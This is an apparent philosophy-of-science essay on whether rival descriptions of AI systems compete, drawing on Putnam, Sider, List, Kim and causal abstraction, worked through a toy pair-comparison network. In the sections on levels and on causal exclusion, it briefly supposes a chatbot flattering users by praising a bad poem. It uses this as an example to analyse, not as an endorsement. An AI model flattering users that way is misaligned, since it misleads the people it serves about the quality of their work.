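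The step from truth to translation is the most doubtful. Tarski's requirement concerns theories of truth that we can state, so it doesn't rule out truths in languages we can't translate. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined people who never develop past the mental age of nine. Much of our physics would still be true even though they couldn't translate it, and other beings might likewise know truths that we can't translate. Kuhn replied to his critics that a historian can learn to use an old word such as "phlogiston" as chemists once did, even without a modern phrase that means the same.

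Neither reply gives much support to the idea that people who describe an AI system at different levels are in different worlds. Davidson's argument about partial translation doesn't depend on the doubtful step, and these people already share a large vocabulary. An engineer who talks about weights and a psychologist who talks about beliefs refer to the same inputs, answers and network.

Davidson's argument does not rule out ordinary differences of concepts. He accepted that a language may have a simple word that matches nothing in another language. We can describe such a difference because speakers of both languages pick out the same objects. For example, we can explain what astronomers before Copernicus meant by "planet" by listing the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Once we have done so, we need not disagree with them over "the sun is a planet", but we still disagree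 about whether the earth goes round the sun.

New words don't guarantee new concepts. Davidson imagined a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to talk about states of the body instead of thoughts and feelings. The minister can't tell from the vocabulary alone whether anyone has obeyed, because the new phrases may express the old concepts. A researcher who replaces "the model believes" with "the activations encode" may have changed her commitments or only her wording. To find out, we would have to see what she infers from each phrase.

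### Three objects or seven

Putnam's best-known example is a world with just three individuals, a, b and c. Most people would count three objects. Some Polish logicians held that any two objects have a sum, which is a further object, so they would also count a+b, a+c, b+c and a+b+c, making seven. If every sum counts, n individuals give 2ⁿ − 1 objects, so the thirteen units of the pair-comparison network make 8,191.

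Putnam thought there was no fact about which count is right. He wrote, in a passage that Rossberg (2008) quotes, that the notions of object and existence have "a multitude of different uses rather than one absolute 'meaning'." According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, Putnam saw different but equivalent descriptions as fundamental to science, and he rejected the idea of a uniquely correct representation of objects both early and late in his career.

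*Is internal realism a philosophy of scheme and content* (Thompson, 2025) argues that Putnam's position is largely unsatisfactory because it relies on the idea of a conceptual scheme. That may be a fair criticism of Putnam's wider philosophy, but the counting example doesn't need untranslatable schemes. Both people in the example accept a, b and c. The Polish logician can translate "there are three objects" as "there are three objects without parts", and the other person can translate "there are seven objects" as "there are seven ways to choose one or more of the individuals".

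It might seem that they disagree only about the word "object". Sider (2009), in *Ontological Realism*, gives a reason to look elsewhere. Take a world with exactly two things that have no parts. Someone who believes in sums will accept this sentence, and someone who doesn't will reject it:

∃x∃y∃z (x ≠ y & x ≠ z & y ≠ z)

It means that there are at least three things, and it doesn't contain the word "object" or any similar noun. If the two people mean different things by it, they must mean different things by "there are".

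Eli Hirsch developed this idea under the name quantifier variance. Eklund (2021), in *Collapse and the Varieties of Quantifier Variance*, points out that philosophers have stated it in several ways that may not be equivalent. In Hirsch and Warren's *Quantifier Variance*, an expression counts as "there is" if people reason with it in the right way, for instance by inferring "there is an F" from "a is F". The modest version, which some opponents of Putnam also accept, says that many possible languages have such an expression and that its meaning varies among them. The strong version adds that if two such languages are equivalent, neither describes reality better than the other. Hirsch and Warren call two languages equivalent if every sentence of each has a counterpart in the other that is true in exactly the same possible circumstances.

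Critics have argued that these meanings of "exists" must collapse into one. A person who counts three objects admits that "a+b exists" is true in the Polish logician's language, so it may seem that she must also admit that a+b exists. Hirsch and Warren reply with a language that is like English except that "dogs" means sharks. In that language "dogs live in the water" is true, but we needn't conclude that dogs live in the water. They also deny that quantifier variance makes objects depend on us, since people could invent the concept of a planet without inventing the planets.

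Sider grants that "there is" could have many meanings but thinks one of them fits the structure of the world best. He asks us to imagine a solid world that is red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. People could draw the dividing line anywhere and still state truths about what lies on each side, but they would miss something if their words ignored the plane where the colour changes. Sider writes in *Writing the Book of the World* that "truth is not enough" for a representation to succeed fully, because the representation must also use the right concepts. He extends this from words like "red" to "there is", so the number of objects could be something people discover, even if they can translate between ways of counting.

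Sider's case from physics is stronger than his case from the coloured blocks. Hans Reichenbach held that we can describe space-time either as curved or as flat with universal forces that distort objects, and that the choice is a convention. Sider thinks physicists discovered that space-time is curved, which makes sense only if some geometrical concepts fit it better than others. But physicists can give reasons for preferring a theory without the universal forces, while comparable reasons for preferring three objects to seven, or seven to three, are much harder to find. Sider also argues that our logical concepts probably fit the world because everyday and scientific theories depend on them. That supports using some notion of "there is", but it doesn't settle how many objects to count.

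His distinction is more useful for deciding which groups of objects matter. If every sum of units is an object, then h1 and h2 together make one, and so do h1 and k4. Together, h1 and h2 track whether the members of the first pair are equal, while h1 and k4 have no obvious role as a group. A researcher who accepts all 8,191 objects still needs a reason to single out the few that explain what the network does, and she can look for one by experiment.

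### Choosing what to observe

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's method of levels of abstraction makes the choice of concepts explicit before anyone makes a claim. A level of abstraction is a collection of observables, which are variables that each have a stated set of possible values and a stated interpretation. Someone tasting a wine might use colour, aroma and body, while someone buying it might use the producer, vintage and price.

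Floridi ties ontological commitment to this choice of level. A person who adopts a level accepts certain types of thing, such as prices. If they then endorse a model stated at that level, they also accept particular instances of those types, such as this bottle's price of twenty euros. As with Quine's criterion, the commitments depend on the values of variables, but Floridi's method also requires people to state in advance which variables they will use and for what purpose.

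For the pair-comparison network, a behavioural description needs only the four inputs and the answer as observables. A computational description adds the results of the two comparisons, and a mechanistic description uses all thirteen activations. If two people write down their observables, they can quickly see whether they have been discussing the same variables.

An analyst is free to choose a level of description, but the claims she then makes about the network can be false. For example, she could include the sum of the four inputs as an observable, since it has a definite value on every run. But if she says the hidden units keep track of that sum, she is making a claim about the network, and their activations show that it is false. Anyone who uses the method therefore has to state where the value of each observable comes from.

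### A test by translation

Hirsch and Warren's definition of equivalent languages suggests a test for disputes about AI systems. The test is to write out the two claims, propose a translation between them, and check whether it preserves both truth and predictions. No one can check "every possible circumstance" for a real system, so the test should specify which inputs the translation covers, and whether it covers internal states and interventions as well as answers.

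In the table, "registers a match" means that h1 and h2 are both 0.

| Claims to compare | Proposed translation | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network consists of 13 objects; it consists of 8,191 | "Object" in the first claim becomes "object that is a single unit" in the second | All inputs and interventions | No case |
| The network registers a match in the first pair; the first pair is equal | Exchange the two sentences | All numerical inputs, if nobody intervenes | When a researcher holds h1 and h2 at 0 while the first pair is unequal |
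| The network compares the pairs; it checks whether the sum of the inputs is even | "The pairs match" becomes "the sum is even" | Answers to the sixteen inputs made of 0s and 1s | The input (0, 2, 1, 1), and claims about the hidden units |

No experiment on the network could settle whether it contains 13 objects or 8,191, so as far as such experiments can show, that dispute is about how to count. The two accounts of the procedure agree only on the sixteen answers, so they make different claims about the network.

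Like a paraphrase, a good translation has to cover a whole way of talking, which here includes what people expect to happen after an intervention. It also has to be settled before we look at new cases, since anyone can make a translation fit by adjusting it after each failure.

The people in the dispute may still reject the translation. Sider contrasts this with an argument over whether geese live by the "bank". Once one person explains that she means the edge of a river and the other that he means a financial institution, both accept the translation and stop arguing. Philosophers who disagree about sums don't accept the translations that others offer them, and Sider calls such translations hostile. He concedes that their hostility doesn't prove that the disagreement is real. But we can ask the objector for a case in which either the original claim or its translation would be true and the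 other false. If the objector can name one, researchers may be able to test it. If not, what remains may be a disagreement about which concepts fit the world's structure, which no experiment on the network will settle.

Suppose two people disagree about whether a chatbot reasons or only predicts the next word. One says it reasons, meaning that it works through intermediate steps that affect its answer. The other might accept this and object only to the word "reasons", in which case they differ in their choice of concepts. But if the other expects the answer to stay the same when a researcher changes those steps, they disagree about how the chatbot works.

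## Deciding whether two descriptions compete

People who describe a chatbot in different words may both be right. Their descriptions compete only if they concern the same system, answer the same question and cannot both be true. It saves effort to make four checks in order:

1. Do the descriptions concern the same system?
2. Do they answer the same question about it?
3. Do they belong to the same level of description?
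4. Is there a way for both to be true?

Identifying the system comes first because one name often covers several things. "It can't multiply large numbers" may be true of a language model but false of a chatbot that uses the model and can pass the problem to a calculator. People can also agree on the system but answer different questions about it, as when one person explains why a model gave a certain answer and another explains how training produced its weights.

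Robertson and Wilson (2024) use a bushfire to illustrate the check on levels in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on levels. Lightning or a discarded match may have started the fire, and anyone who accepts one of these explanations has a reason to reject the other. But someone who blames the lightning can also accept that climate change helped cause the fire by making extreme weather more common. Explanations tend to exclude each other when they are at the same level, but need not when they are at different levels.

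Descriptions at different levels can still conflict. "The pair-comparison network answers yes whenever both pairs are unequal" is a behavioural description, and a list of the network's weights is part of a mechanistic one. The two conflict because the weights produce a "no" for (0, 200, 0, 1), where both pairs are unequal. A difference of level is a reason to look for a way both descriptions could be true, but we still have to find one.

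### Levels as ways of sorting states

The check on levels needs a more exact definition of a level. *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List, 2022) starts with the set of all states a system could be in. A level sorts these states into classes, called a partition, and two states belong to the same class if the level's concepts can't distinguish them. One level is higher than another if its partition is strictly coarser, which means we can get its classes by merging classes of the lower level.

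David Lewis had already used partitions to define what he called subject matters. In one of his examples, quoted in *Levels* (List 2019), two possible worlds are alike with respect to the 17th century if their 17th centuries are exact duplicates, however much the worlds differ otherwise.

In the pair-comparison network, the input determines every activation unless someone intervenes, so the sixteen binary inputs can stand for the network's possible states. The table sorts them in three ways.

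| | No ones | One | Two | Three | Four | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs equal | 0000 | | 0011, 1100 | | 1111 | yes |
| Only the first pair equal | | 0001, 0010 | | 1101, 1110 | | no |
| Only the second pair equal | | 0100, 1000 | | 0111, 1011 | | no |
| Both pairs unequal | | | 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 | | | yes |

The answer divides the inputs into two classes of eight. The results of the two comparisons divide the inputs into four classes of four, which are the rows. The number of ones divides them into five classes, the columns, which contain 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 inputs.

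All the inputs in a row have the same answer, and so do all the inputs in a column. The comparisons and the number of ones therefore each determine the answer, and both belong to a lower level than the answer does. Neither is lower than the other, because neither determines the other. The inputs 0000 and 1111 have the same comparisons but different numbers of ones, while 1100 and 0101 have the same number of ones but different comparisons.

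For this reason List denies that levels must form a single ranking. Biology and geology may both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other, so the question of which of two descriptions is higher-level may have no answer.

The layers of this network do form a ladder, because each layer's activations depend only on the layer before. A layer can merge classes of inputs, but it can't separate inputs that an earlier layer has merged. The first hidden layer treats 00 and 11 alike and distinguishes 01 from 10, so it has three possible states for each pair and divides the sixteen inputs into nine classes. The second hidden layer divides them into four classes, which are the rows of the table, and the output divides them into two.

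The number of ones is nowhere on this ladder, because the first hidden layer already merges 0000, 1100 and 1111.

### Renamings and rivals

Suppose three people propose different algorithms for the network. The first says it compares the members of each pair, and the second says it checks whether each pair sums to an even number. Both say it then answers "yes" if the two results agree. The third says it counts the ones and answers "yes" if the total is even. All three algorithms give the right answer on all sixteen inputs.

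When the inputs are 0s and 1s, "compare each pair" and "check whether each pair sums to an even number" are two names for one procedure. 00 and 11 are the only pairs with equal members and the only pairs with an even sum. We can turn either description into the other by swapping "equal" and "has an even sum", and nothing the network does with these inputs will make one true and the other false.

That holds only if checking for an even sum counts as a single step. Someone might say instead that the network first computes the sum of a pair and then checks whether it is even. This adds a step at which 00 and 11 differ, since their sums are 0 and 2. The first hidden layer contains no such difference, so the longer description is false even on the sixteen inputs.

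"Count the ones and see if the total is even" and "compare each pair" are rival descriptions of the same network. They compete because each is meant to give the steps the network takes from input to answer, and its hidden units lack the count. Their partitions cross, but this alone doesn't make them rivals, because a larger network could have some units that compare pairs and others that count ones.

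We can tell the algorithms apart by their answers alone if we use an input that isn't made of 0s and 1s. The table shows their answers for (2, 0, 0, 0), if we take "counting the ones" to mean adding up the inputs.

| Procedure | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each pair | First pair unequal, second pair equal | no |
| Check whether each pair has an even sum | Sums of 2 and 0, both even | yes |
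| Check whether the total is even | Total of 2 | yes |
| The network itself | y = 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02 | no |

The network's outputs match the comparison description. "Equal" and "has an even sum" are interchangeable only for 0s and 1s, so two people who use these phrases agree about the sixteen original inputs but disagree if they mean their descriptions to cover other numbers too.

### When one level fixes another

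List distinguishes levels of concepts from levels of reality, which consist of facts. Higher-level facts supervene on lower-level facts if the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the lower-level facts do. In the pair task, the answer supervenes on the two comparisons. Several lower-level states can give the same higher-level state, which philosophers call multiple realizability. For example, "both equal" and "both unequal" each give the answer "yes".

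A level can also be a language, and reduction is then a relation between languages. One language reduces to another if we can translate each of its sentences into an equivalent sentence of the other, in a way that preserves logical relations such as consistency. List proves that whenever one language reduces to another, the facts it describes supervene on the facts the other describes.

The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose there are infinitely many possible lower-level states. Then there are more sets of states than sentences, because a language such as English has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers, while an infinite set has uncountably many subsets. A higher-level sentence is true in some set of lower-level states, and there may be no lower-level sentence that is true in exactly that set.

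*Extending List's Levels* (Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz, 2019) gives a case that can be illustrated with an infinite row of switches and a lamp that is on exactly when every switch is on. The switches determine whether the lamp is on. But if the lower-level language can only name individual switches and join sentences with "and", "or" and "not", no sentence in it is equivalent to "the lamp is on", because any finite sentence leaves out some switch that might be off.

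Dewar and colleagues also show that reduction follows under two conditions. The two languages must agree wherever they share vocabulary, and some set of sentences in their combined vocabulary must describe exactly the possible combinations of lower-level and higher-level facts. A theorem by the logician Evert Beth then guarantees a definition of each higher-level term in lower-level terms. List accepts the proof but thinks it covers only special cases. Such a joint description of psychology and physics would come close to a set of laws connecting the two, which we often can't state.

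His counting argument doesn't apply directly to a single AI system. A network that runs on a digital computer and accepts inputs of limited length has finitely many states. If its activations determine whether it has a certain goal, then a list of all the states in which it has the goal is a kind of translation. But for a large model the list would be too long to write down, and it would explain nothing. It would also work only for that network, whereas the word "goal" applies to systems of many designs. So failing to translate talk of a model's goals into talk of its activations is no evidence that the two descriptions compete.

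Some lower-level facts may not determine any higher-level facts. Dewar and colleagues point out that the chemistry of Venus's atmosphere presumably doesn't give rise to any biological facts of interest. Similarly, a network with random weights may have no goals. Someone who denies that a model has goals may be claiming that the model has nothing to describe at that level. Replying that goals belong to a different level of description doesn't answer that claim.

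List thinks that successful levels of description are evidence of levels in reality. He argues that it would be a kind of miracle if science did so well by using different levels and nothing in the world corresponded to them. He cites an opponent, the philosopher John Heil, who thinks this relies on the mistaken idea that we can infer features of the world from the ways we describe it. List's formal results can't settle this disagreement, so his argument has to rest on scientific success. The results let us construct a set of possible worlds from the sentences of any language with a well-behaved logic, whether or not the language is useful.

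### Doubts about levels

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim suspected that talk of levels might be "only a figure of speech". He criticised the common picture in which the things at each level are the parts of the things at the next level up. For example, a slab of marble isn't at a higher level than the smaller pieces of marble that make it up. List agrees and adds that a computer has both physical and computational properties, so we can't say which level the computer belongs to. He therefore assigns facts, rather than things, to levels. Kim suggested defining "higher than" by supervenience, and thought a complete system of levels would look more like a tree than a ladder.

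Supervenience makes levels easy to find, perhaps too easy. Robertson and Wilson complain that purely descriptive levels are easy to produce, because dropping a few decimal places from a description creates a new level. *Refining the levels metaphor* notes that talk of levels requires only a set of items and a way to rank them, as when seniors rank above juniors in an American high school. Anyone who defends a description by saying it belongs to "another level" should therefore say which distinctions that level draws and what they help to explain.

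Angela Potochnik, in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* (2024), argues that philosophers should stop dividing explanations into levels. She looks at explanations scientists have given, such as those that attribute aggressive behaviour to neural pathways, genes or social surroundings. Genes influence neural pathways but aren't parts of them, and social surroundings are a separate influence. These explanations cite different causes of the same behaviour, and ranking them as higher or lower does little to explain how they fit together.

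Potochnik also denies that higher-level explanations are always more general. An explanation's generality depends on which details it leaves out, and two explanations can each leave out different details. The columns and rows of the table are a small example, since the number of ones doesn't show the order of the inputs, while the comparisons don't show whether an equal pair was 00 or 11.

Her criticism applies to much of what people say about AI. Someone might attribute a chatbot's flattery to the ratings people gave its answers during training, the instructions its developer wrote, or the way the user phrased the question. These are different causes, and all may have contributed. Calling them levels would hide the useful question of how much each matters.

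But Potochnik's argument is partly about what scientists happen to study. She objects that philosophers invent their lower-level explanations, since nobody studies the exact atomic structure of a particular peg to find out why it won't fit through a hole. Researchers do study the exact activations of particular neural networks, and they try to match them with the steps of an algorithm. In the pair-comparison network, the activations determine the results of the comparisons, which determine the answer. List's definition describes that relation well, even if it is unsuitable for explaining flattery.

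### What is left for a goal to cause?

Kim is also the source of a more direct challenge to the idea that descriptions at different levels can both be true. Suppose a chatbot praises a bad poem, and someone explains this by its goal of pleasing the user. Its activations were already enough to cause the praise, so it is unclear what was left for the goal to cause. Kim's argument concerned human minds and brains, but we can state it for this case as four claims:

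1. The goal is not identical to any activations, although the activations fix whether the model has it.
2. The activations were sufficient to cause the output.
3. The goal caused the output.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it.

These claims can't all be true. If the activations were sufficient and the goal is distinct from them, the last claim rules out the goal as a cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls a version of that claim the causal exclusion principle, and describes the argument as the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical states without being reducible to them. According to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), Kim thought that mental states do cause things and therefore rejected nonreductive physicalism.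 Someone who applies his reasoning to AI can say that the goal is identical to a pattern of activations, so the two explanations cite the same cause.

The exclusion principle is most convincing when the causes are independent. If two assassins fire fatal shots at the same moment, that is a coincidence, and we shouldn't assume such coincidences are common. But if a model's activations fix its goals, it is no coincidence that the two occur together.

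Another reply is to question what it takes to be a cause. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies (2008) treat a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) states this as two conditions: the effect would not have happened without the cause, and it would still have happened in other, similar circumstances if the cause had been present.

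Suppose the pair-comparison network receives the input (1, 0, 0, 0), so h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the answer is "no". The cause could be the specific fact that h1 is 1, or the more general fact that h1 and h2 are not both 0, which is how the network represents that the first pair is unequal. Swapping the first two objects changes h1 to 0 and h2 to 1, but the answer is still "no", so by this test the specific fact made no difference. The general fact did make a difference, because the answer changes to "yes" when both units are 0.

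But a researcher could also hold h1 at 0 and leave h2 alone. The answer then becomes "yes", so under this change, the specific fact also made a difference. Which facts count as causes depends on which alternatives we treat as relevant. This fits List and Menzies's conclusion that the exclusion principle is true in some cases and false in others, so we cannot use it to rule out higher-level causes in advance.

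In another chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection, the philosopher Brad Weslake examines a related theory called interventionism. Roughly, the theory is that one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while the remaining variables stay fixed. This test makes sense only if we can set the variables independently. We can't change a goal while holding fixed the activations that determine it, so the goal and those activations shouldn't appear in the same causal model. Each can appear in its own model, and a variable counts as a cause if it passes the test in at least one model. Weslake concludes that the exclusion principle is false according to the best version of this theory, but that the way the theory avoids the problem reveals a weakness in it.

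Kim's defenders can answer that a cause must produce its effect, and that making a difference to it isn't enough. On this view, the activations in one layer produce those in the next, and a goal contributes nothing to that process. No experiment on a network will decide whether causation is production or difference-making. But difference-making is the relation that matters for predicting or changing what a model does, and researchers can test for it.

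These replies don't show that goals, rather than activations, cause a model's behaviour. List quotes the philosopher John Campbell's view that psychological states are "control variables" for human actions, meaning that changing them systematically changes behaviour, and that no such variables exist at the physical level. The second claim would be hard to defend for neural networks, because researchers can set single activations and get predictable results. The replies also don't show that any particular model has goals. If changing the supposed goal left the praise for bad poems unchanged, the explanation would be false as a claim about goals, whether or not Kim's argument is sound.

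### "Language models only match patterns"

Kelly argues that calling a language model a pattern-matching engine is accurate but at the wrong level. The phrase describes what training rewards, which is predicting text from regularities in other text, but leaves out the internal organisation that training produced. Kelly compares it to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river follows its particular course.

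If this is what the speaker means, the checks on the system and the question are enough to decide whether the descriptions compete. "Training rewarded the model for matching patterns" describes a training process, while "the model works through a problem in steps" describes the network that training produced. They answer different questions and can both be true.

Often, however, the speaker means something about how the trained model works. The claim might be that it completes a sentence by finding a similar stored one, and has no general procedure for new cases. This does compete with the claim that it has such a procedure. Kelly describes evidence from GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. If a text mentions John and Mary and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model has to continue with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to 26 attention heads, which are components that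 move information between positions in a text. The heads fall into seven groups with different jobs, such as holding back the wrong name and passing on the right one. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model lost the ability.

Kelly takes this as evidence of a reusable procedure rather than a store of sentence templates. The procedure is less general than that contrast suggests. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that circuits like this one are often brittle, and that this one breaks after small changes in sentence structure. A person who says "it only matches patterns" is wrong if they mean there is no procedure with distinct steps, but may be right that the procedure depends on the familiar form of the sentence. We can test how much it depends on that form by varying the sentence, which we couldn't do if the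 dispute were only about levels of description.

The same goes for Kelly's wider claim that researchers who see language models as sequence predictors, as collections of circuits or as quasi-cognitive systems agree about the facts. Kelly's own paper lists facts that some of these views predict or explain better than others. The sequence-prediction view leads us to expect worse performance on rare or altered versions of a familiar task, and Kelly reports that such failures are hard to explain on the quasi-cognitive view without extra assumptions. The sequence-prediction view, however, didn't lead researchers to expect the circuits. When two views lead to different expectations about a reworded problem, their supporters disagree about the model.

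### Symbols or neural networks?

An older dispute is about whether thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time were poor models of the mind. A person who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". We should expect this if the mind combines symbols for dogs, cats and chasing, but nothing in those networks guaranteed it.

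Griffiths and colleagues think that modern networks have undermined this argument. Language models combine familiar elements in new ways. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. People are also less systematic than the argument assumed. For example, knowledge of the world interferes with both people's and language models' judgments about whether an argument is logically valid. If a neural network can behave in this rule-like but imperfect way, the same behaviour in people is weak evidence that they have symbols in their heads.

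The researchers propose to settle much of the dispute by separating the question of what problem a system solves from the question of how it solves it. Language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems, and neural networks acquire their rule-like abilities by training on data that such systems generated. Symbols therefore help specify the problem, at Marr's computational level, while neural networks may describe how a mind or machine approximates the solution, at his algorithmic level. The same formalism can serve either purpose. For example, a psychologist may use logic to define correct inference, or may claim that people carry out the rules of logic step by step.

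Two descriptions don compete if they concern different systems or answer different questions. "Human minds use symbols" and "language models are neural networks" concern different systems. "This network approximates a grammar" and "this network multiplies activations by weights" concern the same system but answer different questions. Descriptions can still conflict over the steps inside a given system, and Griffiths and colleagues leave that dispute open. A network might carry out a traditional symbolic procedure, or it might work so differently that talk of symbols misdescribes it, but they think something in between is more likely.

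The pair-comparison network shows why "symbols or neural networks?" can be a false choice even when the question is about the steps of a computation. Three gates that pass each other 0s and 1s are a small symbolic procedure, and the network's activations match it on the sixteen inputs. On (0, 200, 0, 1), however, the network departs from the procedure, as we would expect if it only approximates it. Its behaviour on the sixteen inputs couldn't have revealed this. Griffiths and colleagues likewise ask for harder tests and for research into the mechanisms of networks.

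### Could the system have done otherwise?

List applies his framework to whether an AI system can have free will, a question where levels seem to matter most. He requires that the system act on something like beliefs and goals, that it have alternatives to choose from, and that its beliefs and goals make a difference to what it does. The obvious objection is that a deterministic algorithm leaves no alternatives, since the system's present state settles what it will do next.

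List replies that what is possible depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold every activation fixed, only one output is possible. If we hold fixed only the facts we use to describe the system as an agent, such as its goals and options, several outputs may be possible, because many sets of activations are compatible with those facts. A system can therefore be deterministic at a lower level and indeterministic at a higher one.

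"The model could have refused" and "its state ruled out a refusal" are then compatible, provided the speakers are describing different levels. A sceptic may insist that free will requires that the model could have refused with every activation the same. That is a different requirement, and a deterministic system can't meet it. List and the sceptic can agree about everything that happens in the machine and still disagree about which kind of possibility matters for free will. The distinction between levels doesn't settle that disagreement.

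Alternatives of List's kind are also easy to find. If we describe the pair-comparison network only by whether its first pair is equal, both answers are possible, but nobody would say that the network chooses between them. List therefore counts the alternatives only if describing the system as an agent that makes choices explains it clearly better than describing it without choices. A chess computer has no free will by this standard, because a rule that takes each board position to the next describes it just as well as saying that it considers the legal moves and picks the best. People meet the standard, and List thinks that an AI system may meet it too if it is so complex that explaining it without goals and choices is infeasible in practice.

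That makes the verdict depend on our tools. Suppose researchers found a short and accurate account of a complex model's algorithm that didn't mention goals. By List's test, we would lose our reason to attribute free will to the model, even though it hadn't changed. He can answer that the usefulness of an explanation is only evidence of what a system is like, and that evidence can change while the system stays the same. But then the difficulty of explaining today's models without mentioning goals is weak evidence that they make choices, since it may only reflect how little we understand their algorithms so far.

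## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Anyone who claims that a chatbot reasons in steps, or that the pair-comparison network compares two pairs, is proposing an algorithm. Showing that the network's answers match the algorithm's can't confirm the proposal, because different algorithms can give the same answers, as they do on the pair task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and inspect the result, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They built each algorithm into 100 networks with different designs and weights. All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time, so we can't infer from a high score which algorithm a network uses.

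Some popular methods for explaining AI systems still rely only on how the systems behave. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs on inputs similar to the one being explained. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that LIME gives the same explanation for any two systems that behave identically, whatever their internal structure.

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, the philosophers Kaplan and Craver (2011) argued for a stricter standard for models of the brain, under which a model explains a phenomenon only if it maps onto the mechanism responsible. The model's variables must correspond to parts of the mechanism, or to their activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts. A model that fails to meet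 this standard may still predict the phenomenon. By this standard, adding up the inputs doesn't explain how the pair-comparison network works, even if it predicts the network's output.

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, objects that some good explanations leave out a system's parts. Neurons with different molecular make-ups can fire in the same characteristic way, and neuroscientists can model them all with two variables, one for whatever drives the voltage up and one for whatever brings it back down. Ross thinks such a model explains the shared behaviour because it doesn't depend on the molecular details. She may be right about neurons, but a claim that a network carries out an algorithm is about the network's own steps, so it is reasonable to require a map here.

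It is less clear how much of the algorithm has to map onto the mechanism. Ross quotes Kaplan as requiring only that at least one variable correspond to a part of the mechanism, along with some of the causal dependencies. An algorithm could meet that requirement even if only one of its steps matched the mechanism.

### Two routes to the same result

The theory of causal abstraction gives a more exact test by treating the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, their possible values, and a rule for each variable that determines its value from the values of others. The pair-comparison algorithm has seven variables: the inputs A1 to A4, the comparison results B1 and B2 (1 for an equal pair, 0 for an unequal one), and the answer C (1 for "yes"). The network has thirteen. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value.

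We need two translations to compare the models. One, written τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. In the version that Geiger, Harding and Icard use in their paper on the pair-comparison network, the test is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the lower-level model (here the network), H is the higher-level model (here the algorithm), and i is an intervention. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm with it. Both sides must give the same state for every intervention that ω can translate.

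The simplest translations come from sorting the network's variables into groups. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group, and a further group holds whatever the algorithm ignores. If translations of this kind pass the test, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. These are the groups for the pair-comparison network:

| Variable of the algorithm | Units of the network | How to translate |
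|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | x1 to x4 | Keep the value |
| B1 | h1 and h2 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | h3 and h4 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y is 0, otherwise 0 |
| None | k1 to k4 | Ignore |

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such translation amounts to three operations. We drop some variables (k1 to k4), merge others (h1 and h2 become one variable), and then merge values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "unequal". Merging values can improve an explanation as well as shorten it. In Yablo's example, a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

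The translation doesn't have to cover values that never occur. Suppose a researcher sets both h1 and h2 to 1. The units are equal, so the table would give "equal" for the first pair, but the later layers would respond as if the pair's two inputs differed by 2. No input puts the units in that state, so we can leave the translation undefined there. It is also undefined for inputs other than 0 and 1, which is why the network's mistake on (0, 200, 0, 1) doesn't refute the match.

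### Borrowing a value from another input

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, called the base, but set an internal variable to the value it has on another input, called the source. The variable therefore takes a value that the network produces on some actual input.

In the base input (0, 0, 1, 1), both pairs are equal, so every hidden unit is 0 and the answer is "yes". On the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. We rerun the base with these two values in place of its own and leave h3 and h4 unchanged. Then k1 and k3 become 1 while k2 and k4 stay at 0, so the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which counts as "no".

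The matching step in the algorithm is to set B1 in the base run to its value from the source, which is 0. B2 is 1 in the base run, so B1 and B2 now differ and the algorithm also outputs "no".

This agreement alone is weak evidence. Another hypothesis is that h1 and h2 hold a copy of the first object and the network does all the comparing later. The swap would then change the first object from 0 to 1, and the network should respond as it would to (1, 0, 1, 1), which is also "no". We can separate the two hypotheses with a source whose first object is 1 but whose first pair is equal.

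| Source | Values of h1 and h2 | Prediction if they hold the comparison | Prediction if they hold the first object | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | no | no | no |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | yes | no | yes |

Sixteen bases and sixteen sources give 256 swaps of this kind. The comparison hypothesis correctly predicts the network's answer in all 256 (100%), and the first-object hypothesis does so in 128 (50%), which is no better than guessing. This share of correct predictions is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

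When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the test measures only ordinary accuracy. Both hypotheses get all sixteen of these cases right, so matching outputs is not enough to tell them apart.

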